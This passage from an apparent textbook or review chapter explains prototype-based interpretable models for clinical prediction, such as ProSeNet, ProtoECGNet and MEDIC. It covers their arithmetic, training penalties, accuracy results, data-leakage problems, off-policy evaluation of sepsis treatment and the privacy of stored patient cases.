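The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard of evidence than most clinical models meet. Aspirin and lithium were accepted because of trials in which some patients took the drug and others did not. The usual evidence for a prediction model is a score on old records, and the asthma rule would have improved that score. A trial that randomly assigned hospitals to use the pneumonia model or not could have exposed the error, but some patients with asthma might have died. Reading the rule cost less than a trial and harmed nobody. Validation could replace readability if it met the standard that London's drug examples require, but a good AUROC does not meet that standard.

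Unlike a drug, a model also receives different inputs when it moves to another hospital. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that its developer had reported. This case supports both sides of the argument over readable models. Hospitals had adopted a proprietary model whose weaknesses they could not inspect, but an independent validation exposed its poor performance, and a readable model might have performed just as badly in a new hospital.

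Knowing which results a prediction includes also helps a doctor decide whether to adjust it. Suppose a model gives the arthritis patient a high risk of liver damage from methotrexate, and the doctor remembers the ALT of 95 at visit 3. The doctor should raise the estimate for that result only if the model ignored it. A readable calculation can show whether it did for an individual patient, which an average result from a trial cannot. Experiments are needed to test whether doctors use this information correctly.

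None of the arguments from drug trials fits a model of treatment policy very well. Validation can show that such a model accurately predicts what doctors do. But if nobody can read the model, a hospital learns little from that accuracy about why its doctors stop methotrexate in some patients and continue it in others.

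## How a prototype sequence network makes a prediction

A prototype sequence network compares a new patient's history with a small set of stored cases, called prototypes, and bases its prediction on how similar they are. Ming and Qu published the best-known version, ProSeNet, in 2019. ProSeNet uses a recurrent network to encode the history as an embedding. This step is as hard to interpret as in any other RNN, but the steps after it are short enough to check with a calculator.

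### From embedding to probability

The encoder turns the patient's history into an embedding, the list of numbers $e$. The model holds each of its $k$ prototypes as another list of numbers, $p_i$, of the same length. It measures the straight-line distance $d_i$ between $e$ and each $p_i$, and converts the distance into a similarity:

$$a_i = \exp(-d_i^2)$$

The similarity is 1 if the two lists are identical. It drops quickly as they move apart, to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Each possible answer $c$, such as "deteriorates" or "stable", then gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the similarities:

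$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{ci}\,a_i, \qquad w_{ci} \ge 0$$

Finally, softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(z_{c'})}$$

Suppose a hospital uses a model with three prototypes to estimate whether a patient on an ordinary ward will deteriorate in the next day. Each embedding has only three numbers here to keep the arithmetic short, and the new patient's embedding is (0.6, −0.2, 0.4).

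| | Prototype A | Prototype B | Prototype C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored case | Breathing rate rose and oxygen fell over 12 hours | Fever settled after antibiotics | Blood pressure dropped suddenly after surgery |
| Prototype vector | (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.0, 0.6, 0.4) | (−0.4, 0.8, −0.6) |
| Squared distance from the patient | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Weight for "deteriorates" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
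| Weight for "stable" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

For prototype A, the differences between the two lists are 0.2, 0.4 and 0, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.2 and the similarity is exp(−0.2) = 0.82. The score for "deteriorates" is 2 × 0.82 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.69, and the score for "stable" is 1.5 × 0.37 = 0.55. Softmax gives "deteriorates" a probability of exp(1.69)/(exp(1.69) + exp(0.55)), which is about 5.4/(5.4 + 1.7), or 0.76.

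### What a clinician would see

A screen on the ward could show the same calculation in words:

A prototype sequence network might estimate a patient's chance of deterioration in the next 24 hours at 76%, based on similarity to three past patients. The current patient is similar to patient A (similarity 0.82), whose breathing rate rose and oxygen fell over 12 hours, and this adds 1.64 to the score for deterioration. The current patient is somewhat similar to patient B (0.37), whose fever settled after antibiotics, and this adds 0.55 to the score for remaining stable. Patient C, whose blood pressure dropped suddenly after surgery, is barely similar (0.05) and adds 0.05 to the score for deterioration.

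These three contributions make up the whole calculation from the embedding onwards, so a doctor can see that the warning rests almost entirely on patient A. Without A, the probability would be 38%. If A had a lung disease that the new patient doesn't have, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the estimate. The screen doesn't show why the encoder placed the new patient so close to A, and it is harder to judge whether doctors should trust a learned measure of similarity.

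The similarities also show when the model has no good precedent. If a patient is far from all three prototypes, every similarity is close to 0, so both scores are too, and the formula returns about 50%. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, that is ten times too high. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) adds a constant to each answer's score, which allows estimates for unfamiliar patients to be closer to the usual frequencies. On this ward, a constant of −2.9 for "deteriorates" would lower the estimate for such a patient to about 5%. A doctor should still treat the result as a guess about patients in general, because no stored case supports it.

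### What came from an earlier image model

ProSeNet adapts a design for recognising images. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits by comparing each image's embedding with 15 learned prototypes. It classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary image network. On a smaller set of car pictures, the prototype network correctly identified which way the car faced 93.5% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary network.

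Ming and Qu kept Li and colleagues' prototype layer, the weighted sum that follows it, and two of the terms that guide training. They replaced the image encoder with a recurrent network and changed the quantity that enters the sum. Li and colleagues multiplied the weights by the squared distances to the prototypes, and the important weights came out negative. For example, the prototype that looked like an 8 had a weight of about −20 for the answer "8", so an image far from that prototype lost many points for "8". The arithmetic works, but a reader has to infer that a negative weight on distance means resemblance favors the answer. ProSeNet uses similarity instead of distance, so a higher number always means a closer resemblance, and a resemblance can only add points.

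Requiring weights of zero or more does not limit what the model can predict, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A prototype with weights of −1 for "deteriorates" and 0 for "stable" gives the same probabilities as one with weights of 0 and 1. The requirement makes the explanation easier to read, because every line on the screen counts in favour of an answer. Matsson and Johansson allow negative weights, so in their version a close resemblance can also count against a treatment.

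Researchers have since applied the approach to other kinds of data. *ProtoTS* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses prototypes arranged in a hierarchy to forecast future values in a series of measurements.

### What training rewards

Training adjusts the encoder, the prototype vectors and the weights together, so as to make a single total as small as possible:

$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda_d R_d + \lambda_c R_c + \lambda_e R_e + \lambda_1 \sum_{c,i} |w_{ci}|$$

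CE is the accuracy term, and the other terms are the diversity, clustering, evidence and sparsity penalties. The builders choose the multipliers $\lambda$, which set how much each penalty counts. The penalties are there because a network trained for accuracy alone could have prototypes that are useless as explanations.

The accuracy term is the cross-entropy, which for one patient is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With the 76% estimate for the ward patient, the term is 0.28 if the patient deteriorates and 1.41 if the patient stays stable. Without this term, the encoder could group patients tightly around well-spaced prototypes that had nothing to do with deterioration. It might group them by age or by the ward's routine for taking blood.

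The diversity term penalises prototypes that are too close together:

$$R_d = \sum_{i<j} \max\left(0,\ d_{\min} - \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert\right)^2$$

If the minimum distance $d_{\min}$ is 1, two prototypes 0.4 apart add a penalty of 0.36, and two that are at least 1 apart add none. Without the penalty, several prototypes can end up representing almost the same kind of case. The clinician's screen would then list three nearly identical patients as if they were separate evidence, and other kinds of patient would have no prototype.

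*Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (2019) used a similar penalty and ten prototypes to classify heart traces from newborn babies in intensive care. Adding the penalty made the prototypes more varied and the predictions more accurate, but an extremely strong penalty made the prototypes begin to bunch together again.

The clustering and evidence terms look almost alike:

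$$R_c = \sum_{x} \min_i \lVert e(x) - p_i \rVert^2, \qquad R_e = \sum_{i} \min_x \lVert p_i - e(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ runs over the training patients and $e(x)$ is the embedding of patient $x$. The clustering term measures the distance from each patient to the nearest prototype, and the evidence term measures the distance from each prototype to the nearest patient.

Suppose the training patients form two tight groups. If both prototypes are in the same group, the evidence penalty is small because each prototype is close to a patient, but the clustering penalty is large because the patients in the other group have no prototype near them. Without the clustering penalty, the model would have to predict for those patients from tiny differences in how weakly they resemble each prototype. Now suppose each group has a prototype, and a third prototype is far from every patient. The clustering penalty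 is small because every patient is near one of the other two prototypes, but the evidence penalty is large. Without the evidence penalty, the third prototype could still affect predictions even though no real case resembles it.

Li and colleagues tested for both failures on their car pictures. When they removed the evidence term, the prototypes no longer looked like real cars. When they removed clustering instead, some prototypes were nearly identical and the set did not represent the full range of pictures.

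The sparsity term penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes unhelpful ones to zero. In the ward example, three of the six weights are zero, so each prototype supports a single answer. Without this term, every prototype would usually have some weight for every answer, and patient A might add 2.3 to "deteriorates" and 0.3 to "stable". The probability would be the same as with weights of 2 and 0, but a doctor would have to subtract one weight from the other to see what A's case implied.

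### Tying each prototype to a real patient

During training, a prototype is a list of numbers that can move to any position, including one that matches no patient's history. A doctor can't read such a list. Li and colleagues made their prototypes readable by training a decoder, a second network that turns an embedding back into a picture. Their car prototypes all came out in the same average colour because the network had learned that colour doesn't affect which way a car faces. A decoder for hospital records could similarly produce a blended patient with a combination of blood results that no real person would have.

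ProSeNet uses projection instead. Every few passes through the training data, the procedure finds the training sequence whose embedding is closest to each prototype and moves the prototype to that exact position:

$$s_i = \arg\min_{s}\ \lVert e(s) - p_i \rVert, \qquad p_i \leftarrow e(s_i)$$

The prototype now has a real history, $s_i$, which the screen can display. As training continues, the encoder changes and the prototype gradually matches $s_i$ less closely, so the procedure has to project again. If training ends with a projection, the displayed case is exactly the one the model uses in its calculation.

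Projection can change predictions, depending on how far the prototypes move. Suppose that before projection, prototype A is at (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and the nearest real patient is at (0.7, 0.2, 0.4). This small move raises the ward patient's estimated risk from 76% to 77%. If the nearest real patient is instead at (−0.2, 0.2, 0.4), the estimated risk falls to 60%, although the ward patient's data haven't changed. The evidence term makes such large changes less likely by keeping prototypes close to real cases throughout training.

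*This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced a prototype network that compares parts of images. It proves that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, any image the network had classified correctly with enough confidence keeps its classification. The theorem doesn't cover ProSeNet, but the same reasoning applies, because moving a prototype slightly changes its similarities only slightly and so doesn't change a prediction made with a wide enough margin. Predictions for patients near the borderline could still change.

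A drawback of using a real patient is that the record contains many details but doesn't show which ones the encoder used. A doctor might notice that patient A was 84 and assume that age explained the resemblance, when the encoder had mainly responded to the falling oxygen. By contrast, Li and colleagues' decoded cars were uniform in colour, which hinted that colour was irrelevant.

### Shortening the stored case

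One remedy is to shorten the stored case to the events that matter. Ming and Qu let a prototype be a training sequence with some events deleted, as long as the embedding of the shortened sequence stays close to the prototype vector. For example, a routine blood test can be left out if deleting it hardly changes the embedding.

Checking every shortened version is impractical, because a record with 20 events has over a million of them and each extra event doubles the number. ProSeNet therefore uses beam search, which starts with the few complete sequences closest to the prototype and tries deleting each event from each of them. It keeps the few versions whose embeddings are closest to the prototype and repeats the process with those. The best version found along the way becomes the stored case, and the model uses its embedding in predictions.

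If the search keeps three candidates at a time, a 20-event record needs at most about 630 trial deletions instead of a million. The number of trial deletions still grows with the square of the record's length, and an intensive care stay with hourly measurements soon has hundreds of steps. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) concludes that ProSeNet may be practical only for fairly short sequences.

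Deleting events works better for text than for medical records. A restaurant review keeps its meaning when reduced to "food great, service slow", but a patient history reduced to "creatinine 90, creatinine 180" shows only that a marker of kidney function doubled. It doesn't show whether this took two days or two years, and a doctor would respond very differently in each case. In their work on sepsis, Matsson and Johansson avoid this problem by using only unbroken stretches of a record, from its beginning up to some moment. One of their prototypes covers a patient's first few four-hour periods of treatment, with a chart of heart rate, blood pressure, an organ failure score and the doses given. This takes longer to read than a list of key events, but doctors use this format every day.

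### Editing the prototypes

Because the prototypes are actual sequences, a medical expert can edit them without knowing how to program. The expert can delete a misleading prototype, shorten or rewrite one, or add one for a type of patient that the model missed. The encoder converts each new or edited sequence into a vector, which becomes the prototype. The model then trains a little longer to adapt the encoder and the weights to the revised set, while the edited prototypes stay tied to the sequences the expert chose.

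*ProtoSteer* (2019) describes an interface that the same research team built for this. It shows each prototype with its weights, the number of training cases closest to it, and how often the model is right about those cases. An expert can find the prototypes that lead to many errors, search the training data for a better example, and compare the model before and after a change. In case studies with text reviews and vehicle fault logs, experts made the prototypes more concise while accuracy stayed about the same. Those studies did not involve doctors or patients.

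Editing the prototypes gives a doctor only limited control over what the model learns. Suppose the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had trained a prototype network, and a doctor noticed a stored patient with asthma who counted strongly towards survival. The doctor could delete that patient, but the extra training would still reward the model for using the misleading link between asthma and survival. The encoder could learn to place patients with asthma near another low-risk prototype whose record didn't mention asthma. Unlike Caruana and colleagues' model, a prototype network has no separate term for asthma that a doctor could delete, because the effect of asthma is spread through the encoder and can't easily be located.

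### The original results

Ming and Qu tested ProSeNet on vehicle fault logs, restaurant reviews, protein sequences and heartbeats. Only the heartbeats were medical data. The model sorted single beats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into five groups, including normal beats and early beats from the lower chambers. Cardiologists had already labelled every beat, so the model was learning to recognise the shape of a beat, not to predict what a doctor would do next or what would happen to a patient.

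| | ProSeNet | Same kind of network without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Precision, averaged over the groups | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Recall, averaged over the groups | 92.6% | 89.3% |

Accuracy is the share of all beats that a network labels correctly. The difference is 3 beats in every 1,000, which suggests that prototypes barely reduce accuracy. But about 83% of the beats in this database are in the normal group, so a program that labelled every beat normal would be about 83% accurate. Averages over the groups count the rare types as heavily as the common one. By these averages, ProSeNet found more of the beats in a typical group, but more of its labels were wrong. A clinic screening for rare beats might accept that trade-off, but one that already had too many false alarms would not.

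These percentages are weak evidence of how either network would do with a new patient. Ming and Qu followed a procedure from *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018), which cuts recordings from 47 people into separate beats and divides them between training and testing without keeping each person's beats together. One person's beats tend to look alike, so a network can do well in the test because it was trained on other beats from the same people.

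Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network*, rebuilt Kachuee and colleagues' network to measure how much this matters. The network reached 93.1% accuracy when beats were divided at random between the training and test sets. When the two sets contained different people, it reached 81.2%, while calling every beat normal would have scored 89%. It found 83% of the supraventricular beats (early beats from the upper part of the heart) in the random test, but none in the test on different people.

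The much newer *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) shows the same effect. Dividing beats at random raised the share of supraventricular beats found from 9.7% to 90.0%. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that many studies published between 2017 and 2024 still tested their models on people whose beats were also in the training data.

ProSeNet and the model it was compared with were tested on the same data, so the comparison still has some value. But having the same patients in the training and test data need not help both models equally. A prototype network could benefit from having a stored beat that comes from the patient being tested. The published figures are not enough to tell whether the gap between the models would be wider or narrower with new patients.

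### How many prototypes, and do people agree with them?

With very few prototypes, ProSeNet has to match quite different cases to the same prototype. Ming and Qu found that accuracy rose quickly as they added the first prototypes and then levelled off. Matsson and Johansson saw a similar pattern when they predicted how doctors treat sepsis. Going from 10 prototypes to 50 or 100 made little difference to accuracy.

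That is convenient because every extra prototype makes the whole model harder to understand. Extra prototypes can also clutter the explanation for a single patient, since ten of them might all be fairly similar to that patient. Matsson and Johansson therefore set all but the few highest similarities to zero before calculating the prediction, and keeping two was enough to work well on their data. In the ward example, keeping only A and B changes the risk from 76% to 75%. From the embedding onwards, the calculation then uses only the two cases shown on the screen.

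This kind of explanation helps only if people agree that the cases are alike. Ming and Qu tested this with online workers and restaurant reviews. They showed the workers a review, the prototype the model rated most similar, and some random other prototypes, and asked which prototype matched the review best. The model's choice agreed with the majority of workers about 62% of the time. Where enough workers preferred a different prototype, the researchers edited the set of prototypes to reflect that preference, and agreement rose to 68% after retraining.

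In nearly a third of cases, most people did not pick the prototype that the edited model had used. They were comparing short texts about food and service, which takes no special training, and the alternatives were random prototypes rather than close competitors. Patient histories are longer and harder to compare, and only clinicians could judge whether two of them are similar in ways that matter for treatment.

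## Prototype models in medicine and the limits of explanation by resemblance

Ming and Qu's heartbeat model kept 23 prototypes, and two independent cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes made sense. But doctors rarely need help with a single heartbeat, and researchers have since built prototype models for full ECG recordings, hospital records and tables of blood results. Their prototypes range from a real patient's chart to a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any real patient, so "this patient resembles that case" means something different in each model.

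### What the models store

In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied prototypes to standard hospital ECGs, which record the heart for ten seconds from 12 angles. They used 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, and each recording had one or more of 71 labels. A cardiologist and an internist first sorted the labels by how a doctor recognises each condition. For 16 rhythm disorders and three diffuse conditions, a doctor needs the whole recording, so each prototype is a whole recording. The other 52 conditions change the shape of the trace over a short time, so their prototypes are stretches of about one second. In one example, the model identified a heart attack by matching seconds 5.0 to 5.9 of the new recording with seconds 8.9 to 9.8 of a stored one.

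*ProtoEHR* (Cai, Liu et al., 2025) uses the diagnoses, procedures and drugs in MIMIC records. It has prototypes for single codes, hospital visits and whole patients, but training never ties them to real cases. To interpret a patient prototype, the researchers listed the most common diagnoses and procedures among the 300 patients for whom it had the most weight. For a prototype that mattered more in long hospital stays, the lists included heart bypass surgery and surgical complications. For another that mattered more in short stays, they included unexplained chest pain and routine chest X-rays. Each list summarizes a group of patients rather than describing a single case. Because the researchers compiled the lists after training, they are post-hoc explanations, even though the prototypes take part in the prediction.

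Doctors often describe test results as low, normal or high. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) presents MEDIC, a network whose prototypes take a similar form. MEDIC learns three ranges for each test, selects small groups of features, and replaces each learned prototype with the closest matching group from a real patient. One prototype for liver cirrhosis combines bilirubin between 0.79 and 3.43, a liver that is not enlarged, and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin. Some of the learned boundaries are close to the ones doctors use. For albumin, a blood protein, MEDIC's lowest range ends at 3.70 g/dL, and the clinical lower limit is 3.5.

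Matsson and Johansson stayed closest to ProSeNet. Each of their prototypes is the record of a real sepsis patient up to some moment.

### How accurate they are

| Source | What the model predicts | Prototype model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Labels on an ECG | 0.913 | 0.925 |
| Cai and colleagues | Death at the next visit, within 30 days | 0.892 | 0.884 |
| Cai and colleagues | Drugs prescribed at the current visit | 0.958 | 0.959 |
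| Karolczak and Stefanowski | Outcome of cirrhosis | 0.689 | 0.684 |
| Matsson and Johansson | Doctors' treatment of sepsis | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The scores are AUROCs, except those for cirrhosis, which combine sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model identifies) and specificity (the share without it whom the model correctly rules out). The death and cirrhosis rows concern what happened to patients, while the prescription and sepsis treatment rows concern what doctors did. The ECG model learns to read a recording as a specialist would.

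In most rows the gap is too small to mean much. The ECG score weights all 71 labels equally, and a handful had only one positive recording in the test set, so a single recording can move the average. When Sethi and colleagues weighted the labels by how common they were, the prototype model scored 0.907 and the black box 0.908.

The lead in predicting death is also smaller than the uncertainty in either score, which is more than 0.01. Some of that lead may come from something other than the prototypes. The network also uses a map of how diagnoses, procedures and drugs relate to one another, which Cai and colleagues built with language models. Removing the patient prototypes lowered the model's AUPRC for predicting death from 0.170 to 0.136, while removing the map lowered it to 0.089.

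Karolczak and Stefanowski tested MEDIC on three small datasets. On the chronic kidney disease dataset, which has 158 patients, MEDIC scored 1.000 and an ordinary decision tree scored 0.989, a difference of about one patient. On the diabetes dataset, the tree scored only 0.004 lower than MEDIC, so a hospital could get nearly the same accuracy from a much simpler readable model.

A more serious problem is that five of MEDIC's 14 cirrhosis prototypes include the number of days since the patient registered. In this dataset, the count stops when the patient dies, has a liver transplant or reaches the end of the study. A doctor making a prediction could not know that number, and a low one often means that the patient died early. The other models in the comparison probably had the same unfair advantage, so MEDIC's ranking may still hold, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would predict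 in a clinic. Anyone who knows the dataset can find the flaw by reading the prototypes, much as doctors found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model.

### Judging a new treatment policy from old records

Matsson and Johansson did not build their sepsis model to advise doctors. They wanted to know whether old records can show that a proposed treatment policy is better than current practice. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose treatment agrees with the new policy. The weight of a patient is

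$$w = \prod_t \frac{p_{\text{new}}(A_t \mid H_t)}{p_{\text{doctors}}(A_t \mid H_t)}$$

where $A_t$ is the treatment the patient received at step $t$ and $H_t$ is the history up to then. Suppose doctors give fluids to a certain kind of patient 25% of the time and the new policy would do so 75% of the time. A patient who received fluids then counts three times. After two such decisions in a row, the patient counts nine times. A patient who received a treatment that the new policy would never give counts zero times. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates how well patients would do under the new policy.

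Nobody knows the probabilities with which doctors chose each treatment, so researchers must estimate them with a model. Using MIMIC records, Matsson and Johansson tried several such models, including black boxes, to evaluate two policies. One was the AI Clinician, a published policy learned by a computer from the same kind of records. The other was to give no patient any of the drugs or fluids. Both appeared to save more lives than the doctors had, especially the policy of withholding treatment from everyone.

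That result is absurd, and the prototypes help explain it. The model describes the doctors' behaviour using ten stored patients. One of them was probably severely ill and received aggressive treatment. Doctors almost never leave such patients untreated, so nearly all of them get a weight of zero under the no-treatment policy. The estimate then depends mostly on patients who were well enough for doctors to leave untreated, and most of those survived.

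The prototypes also cast doubt on the AI Clinician. For patients like one fairly healthy prototype, it recommends fluids where doctors usually give nothing, so the few patients who received fluids get very large weights. For two other prototypes, it recommends a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs that the doctors never used, so the records can't show whether it works. For one of these two groups, the AI Clinician looked better than the doctors at the start of treatment but worse eight hours later.

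A black-box model of the doctors' decisions would have produced the same misleading totals without showing which kinds of patient caused them. But the prototype model was less accurate, predicting the exact treatment 57% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary recurrent network. Errors in the probabilities multiply over a long stay, so small differences can grow. Matsson and Johansson measured the effect in a simulator that scores survival as 1 and death as −1. Their simpler prototype model, which sees only the latest state, missed the true value of a policy by 0.46 on average, and an ordinary network missed it by 0.40. Both errors are large on that scale, so the choice of model matters less than the inaccuracy of the method itself.

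Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, later proposed avoiding the problem by building new policies only from treatments that doctors already use often for each kind of patient. Researchers can then use the records to test these policies fairly, but they can never use this method to discover a treatment that nobody tries.

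### Similar in what respect?

Because the encoder is a black box, a doctor cannot tell why the new patient in the earlier ward example had a similarity of 0.82 to patient A. The reason might be the falling oxygen, a drug both patients took, or how often the nurses measured them.

Even the people who build these models have to guess what a match is based on. Sethi and colleagues wrote that their network "appears to have identified a match" from a raised segment of the heart trace, a sign of a heart attack. Their training method is another reason for caution, because it pulls two prototypes together if their labels often occur in the same patients. The pull is stronger when the overlap is higher. If 100 patients have condition X, 50 have condition Y and 30 have both, the overlap is 30 out of 120, or 0.25. This method raised the AUROC from 0.886 to 0.913, but it also means that two recordings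 can end up close together partly because their diagnoses tend to occur together, even if the traces look different.

The best-known experiments on this problem used only images. In 2021 Hoffmann and colleagues made a network match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's belly by adding noise to photographs that was too faint for people to notice. They also showed that barely visible image compression could change which pictures the network treated as similar. In 2025 Baniecki and Biecek gave a bird-recognition network prototypes that were pictures of cars. The network still recognised birds well, although its explanations no longer made sense.

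Patient records may not behave exactly like photographs, because a doctor can see that a potassium result has changed but cannot see faint noise in an image. Still, image compression has a plausible medical equivalent in the habits of individual hospitals, such as rounding temperatures to the nearest half degree or taking blood at six every morning. An encoder could learn to group patients by these habits, and a doctor comparing two charts would probably never notice.

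MEDIC offers a rare chance to check a similarity score by hand, because its prototypes consist of conditions that a patient either meets or doesn't. Karolczak and Stefanowski published the data of one cirrhosis patient, whom the model correctly expected to die, along with the five most similar prototypes. The second on the list has a similarity of 0.846:

| Condition in the prototype | The patient |
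|---|---|
| Liver not enlarged | Enlarged |
| No spider-shaped blood vessels | None |
| Cholesterol at least 667 | 370 |
| Copper at least 103.76 | 42 |

The patient meets one of the four conditions. All top five prototypes require a liver of normal size, which this patient does not have. Two of the model's 14 prototypes require an enlarged liver, but neither is among the top five. The paper's commentary nevertheless lists the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals behind the prediction.

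The likely cause is that MEDIC turns each group of features into an embedding before comparing it with a prototype. The prototypes are readable, but the distance between embeddings need not follow the readable conditions. The five similarities are also close together, from 0.798 to 0.864, so a small change could reorder the list. A doctor who trusted the list would have formed a false belief about the patient's liver, though one patient from one small dataset does not show how often such mismatches happen.

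### What human ratings can settle

Doctors have rated prototypes more often than they have rated how well prototypes match new cases. In Sethi and colleagues' study, a cardiologist and an internist scored every prototype ECG from 1 to 5 for clarity and for how typical it was of its condition. The cardiologist's scores averaged 4.5 for clarity and 4.3 for typicality, and the internist's averaged 4.7 and 3.6. Neither doctor saw a new patient's ECG next to the prototype, so the ratings measure the quality of the examples but not whether the matches make sense. Sethi and colleagues also did not test whether the prototypes change doctors' decisions. Barnett and colleagues did test this, using a model for EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity.

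Another EEG model, *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), detects signs of epilepsy and accounts for disagreement among doctors. It is trained on the share of experts who saw those signs in each recording. Some of its prototypes are recordings on which all eight experts agreed, and others are recordings on which they split four to four. When a new recording matches a split case, the doctor can see that it may also be hard to judge.

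Training may affect how convincing the matches look. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) first trained an ECG network without labels, using pairs of recordings from the same patient. The network therefore learned patterns that recur in a person's heart rather than patterns that separate diagnoses. The researchers then assigned the prototypes to diagnoses and tied them to real recordings. People rated the resulting explanations higher than those from a network trained with labels throughout. Song and colleagues also cite a user study of an earlier image model in which classes shared prototypes. Sharing keeps the set of prototypes small, but it made the model significantly harder for people to interpret.

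### Ways to narrow the resemblance down

A prototype that is a short stretch of an ECG gives the doctor far less to compare than a whole recording, but signal outside the highlighted stretch also affects the score. Sethi and colleagues read these stretches with a standard 18-layer image network adapted to ECGs. In a network of this design, each output position can draw on more than four seconds of the input, so the score for a one-second stretch can depend on about five seconds of signal, although the nearest part usually counts most. The model also averages the five best-matching positions in the new recording, whereas the published example highlights only one.

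MEDIC names the features, so a doctor can check them. In the cirrhosis example, this exposed the mismatch, which "similar to patient 12" alone would have hidden, but did not prevent it. A developer could prevent it by calculating similarity as the share of conditions the patient meets, which would give the second prototype a score of 0.25. The published results don't show how this change would affect MEDIC's accuracy.

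Another option is to test the similarity without changing the model. In the ward example, a program could replace the new patient's falling oxygen with normal values and recalculate the similarity to patient A. A drop from 0.82 to 0.30 would mean that oxygen matters a great deal, while a drop to only 0.81 after changing the patient's age would mean that age hardly matters. Like other methods that alter records, this post-hoc explanation of the encoder can create unusual patients, such as one with normal oxygen and a very high breathing rate, and the encoder might respond to them unpredictably.

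The most direct remedy is to compare the measurements themselves, without the encoder. Suppose two patients differ by half a standard deviation in blood sugar, one standard deviation in blood pressure and two in age. The squared distance is 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25, and age accounts for 76% of it. A doctor can see why the two are far apart and can object if age should not count so heavily.

*Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare* (Rana, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this general kind, ProtoPal, built from the first checkups of 92,174 people at a Japanese hospital. It compares people on their measurements and lifestyle answers. To estimate a person's risk of a disease, it takes the nearest prototypes, adding more until they include at least one healthy and one diseased, and weights each by the inverse of its distance. The risk score is the diseased prototypes' share of the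 total weight. With diseased prototypes at distances 1 and 2 and a healthy one at distance 4, the score is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.86. The distance is somewhat less transparent than the simple sum above, because the model learns to ignore certain combinations of changes.

Rana and colleagues compared ProtoPal with the Cox model, a standard formula for predicting when an event will happen. ProtoPal had the higher AUROC for 12 of 17 diseases, including type 2 diabetes (0.855 against 0.817). It did worse for chronic kidney disease (0.751 against 0.807) and much worse for one kind of brain haemorrhage (0.710 against 0.830). The study did not include a black-box model, so the results do not show how much the simpler distance reduces accuracy.

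ProtoPal also used only one visit per person, and histories are harder to compare directly. The arthritis patient's liver enzyme rose at visit 3. If another patient had the same reaction at visit 7, comparing the two patients visit by visit would show large differences at visits 3 and 7 and no resemblance. A hand-built summary of each history would fix this, but someone has to design one for each disease. A learned encoder avoids that work, but then nobody can see what makes two histories similar.

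### Showing a real patient to strangers

A prototype is most convincing when it is a real patient's record, but a real record also reveals the most about that patient. Bektaş and Gönen think it helps to use real patients as prototypes because a doctor can then see an actual medical record. But that doctor may have had no part in the patient's care, and the patient may never have agreed to be used as an example. If the hospital shares its model with others, it must also share the stored records, because the explanation requires them even though the calculation uses only the prototype's vector.

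Removing the patient's name from a stored case does not guarantee anonymity. A chart with age, drug doses and a reading every four hours may fit only one person, and a colleague or relative who knows when that person was ill could recognise it. The risk is greatest for unusual patients, whose cases are often the most useful to store.

Several of the designs above reveal less about individual patients. Cai and colleagues' learned vectors do not display any single patient. A MEDIC prototype shows a few ranges instead of a full record, although a set of nine conditions may still fit only one of 312 patients. Bektaş and Gönen would accept synthetic prototypes with medically plausible values, and the people shown in Rana and colleagues' figures are synthetic.

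A hospital can also blur a real record, for example by rounding ages and laboratory values. If the model kept using the original patient's embedding, the explanation would be slightly false. The hospital should instead run the blurred record through the encoder and use the new embedding as the prototype, as ProSeNet does when an expert edits a case. The record on the screen is then the one the model uses in its calculation, and the hospital can measure how much the blurring reduces accuracy.

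### Patients with no close match

A model with ten or twenty prototypes cannot have one for every disease, and training favours patients with common diseases. Suppose 20 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and each has a squared distance of 3 from the nearest prototype. Together they add 60 to ProSeNet's clustering penalty, so moving a prototype next to them would remove at most 60. If that prototype is currently the nearest one for 1,000 patients with common diseases, and the move raises the squared distance of each from 0.5 to 0.6, their share of the penalty rises by 100, so training will leave the prototype where it is.

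Sethi and colleagues reserve prototypes for each of their 71 labels, so even a rare diagnosis has stored examples. This works only for labelled conditions. Song and colleagues' method needs fewer labelled recordings and outperformed ordinary prototype training with as few as 256, but many rare diseases have fewer cases than that in any one hospital.

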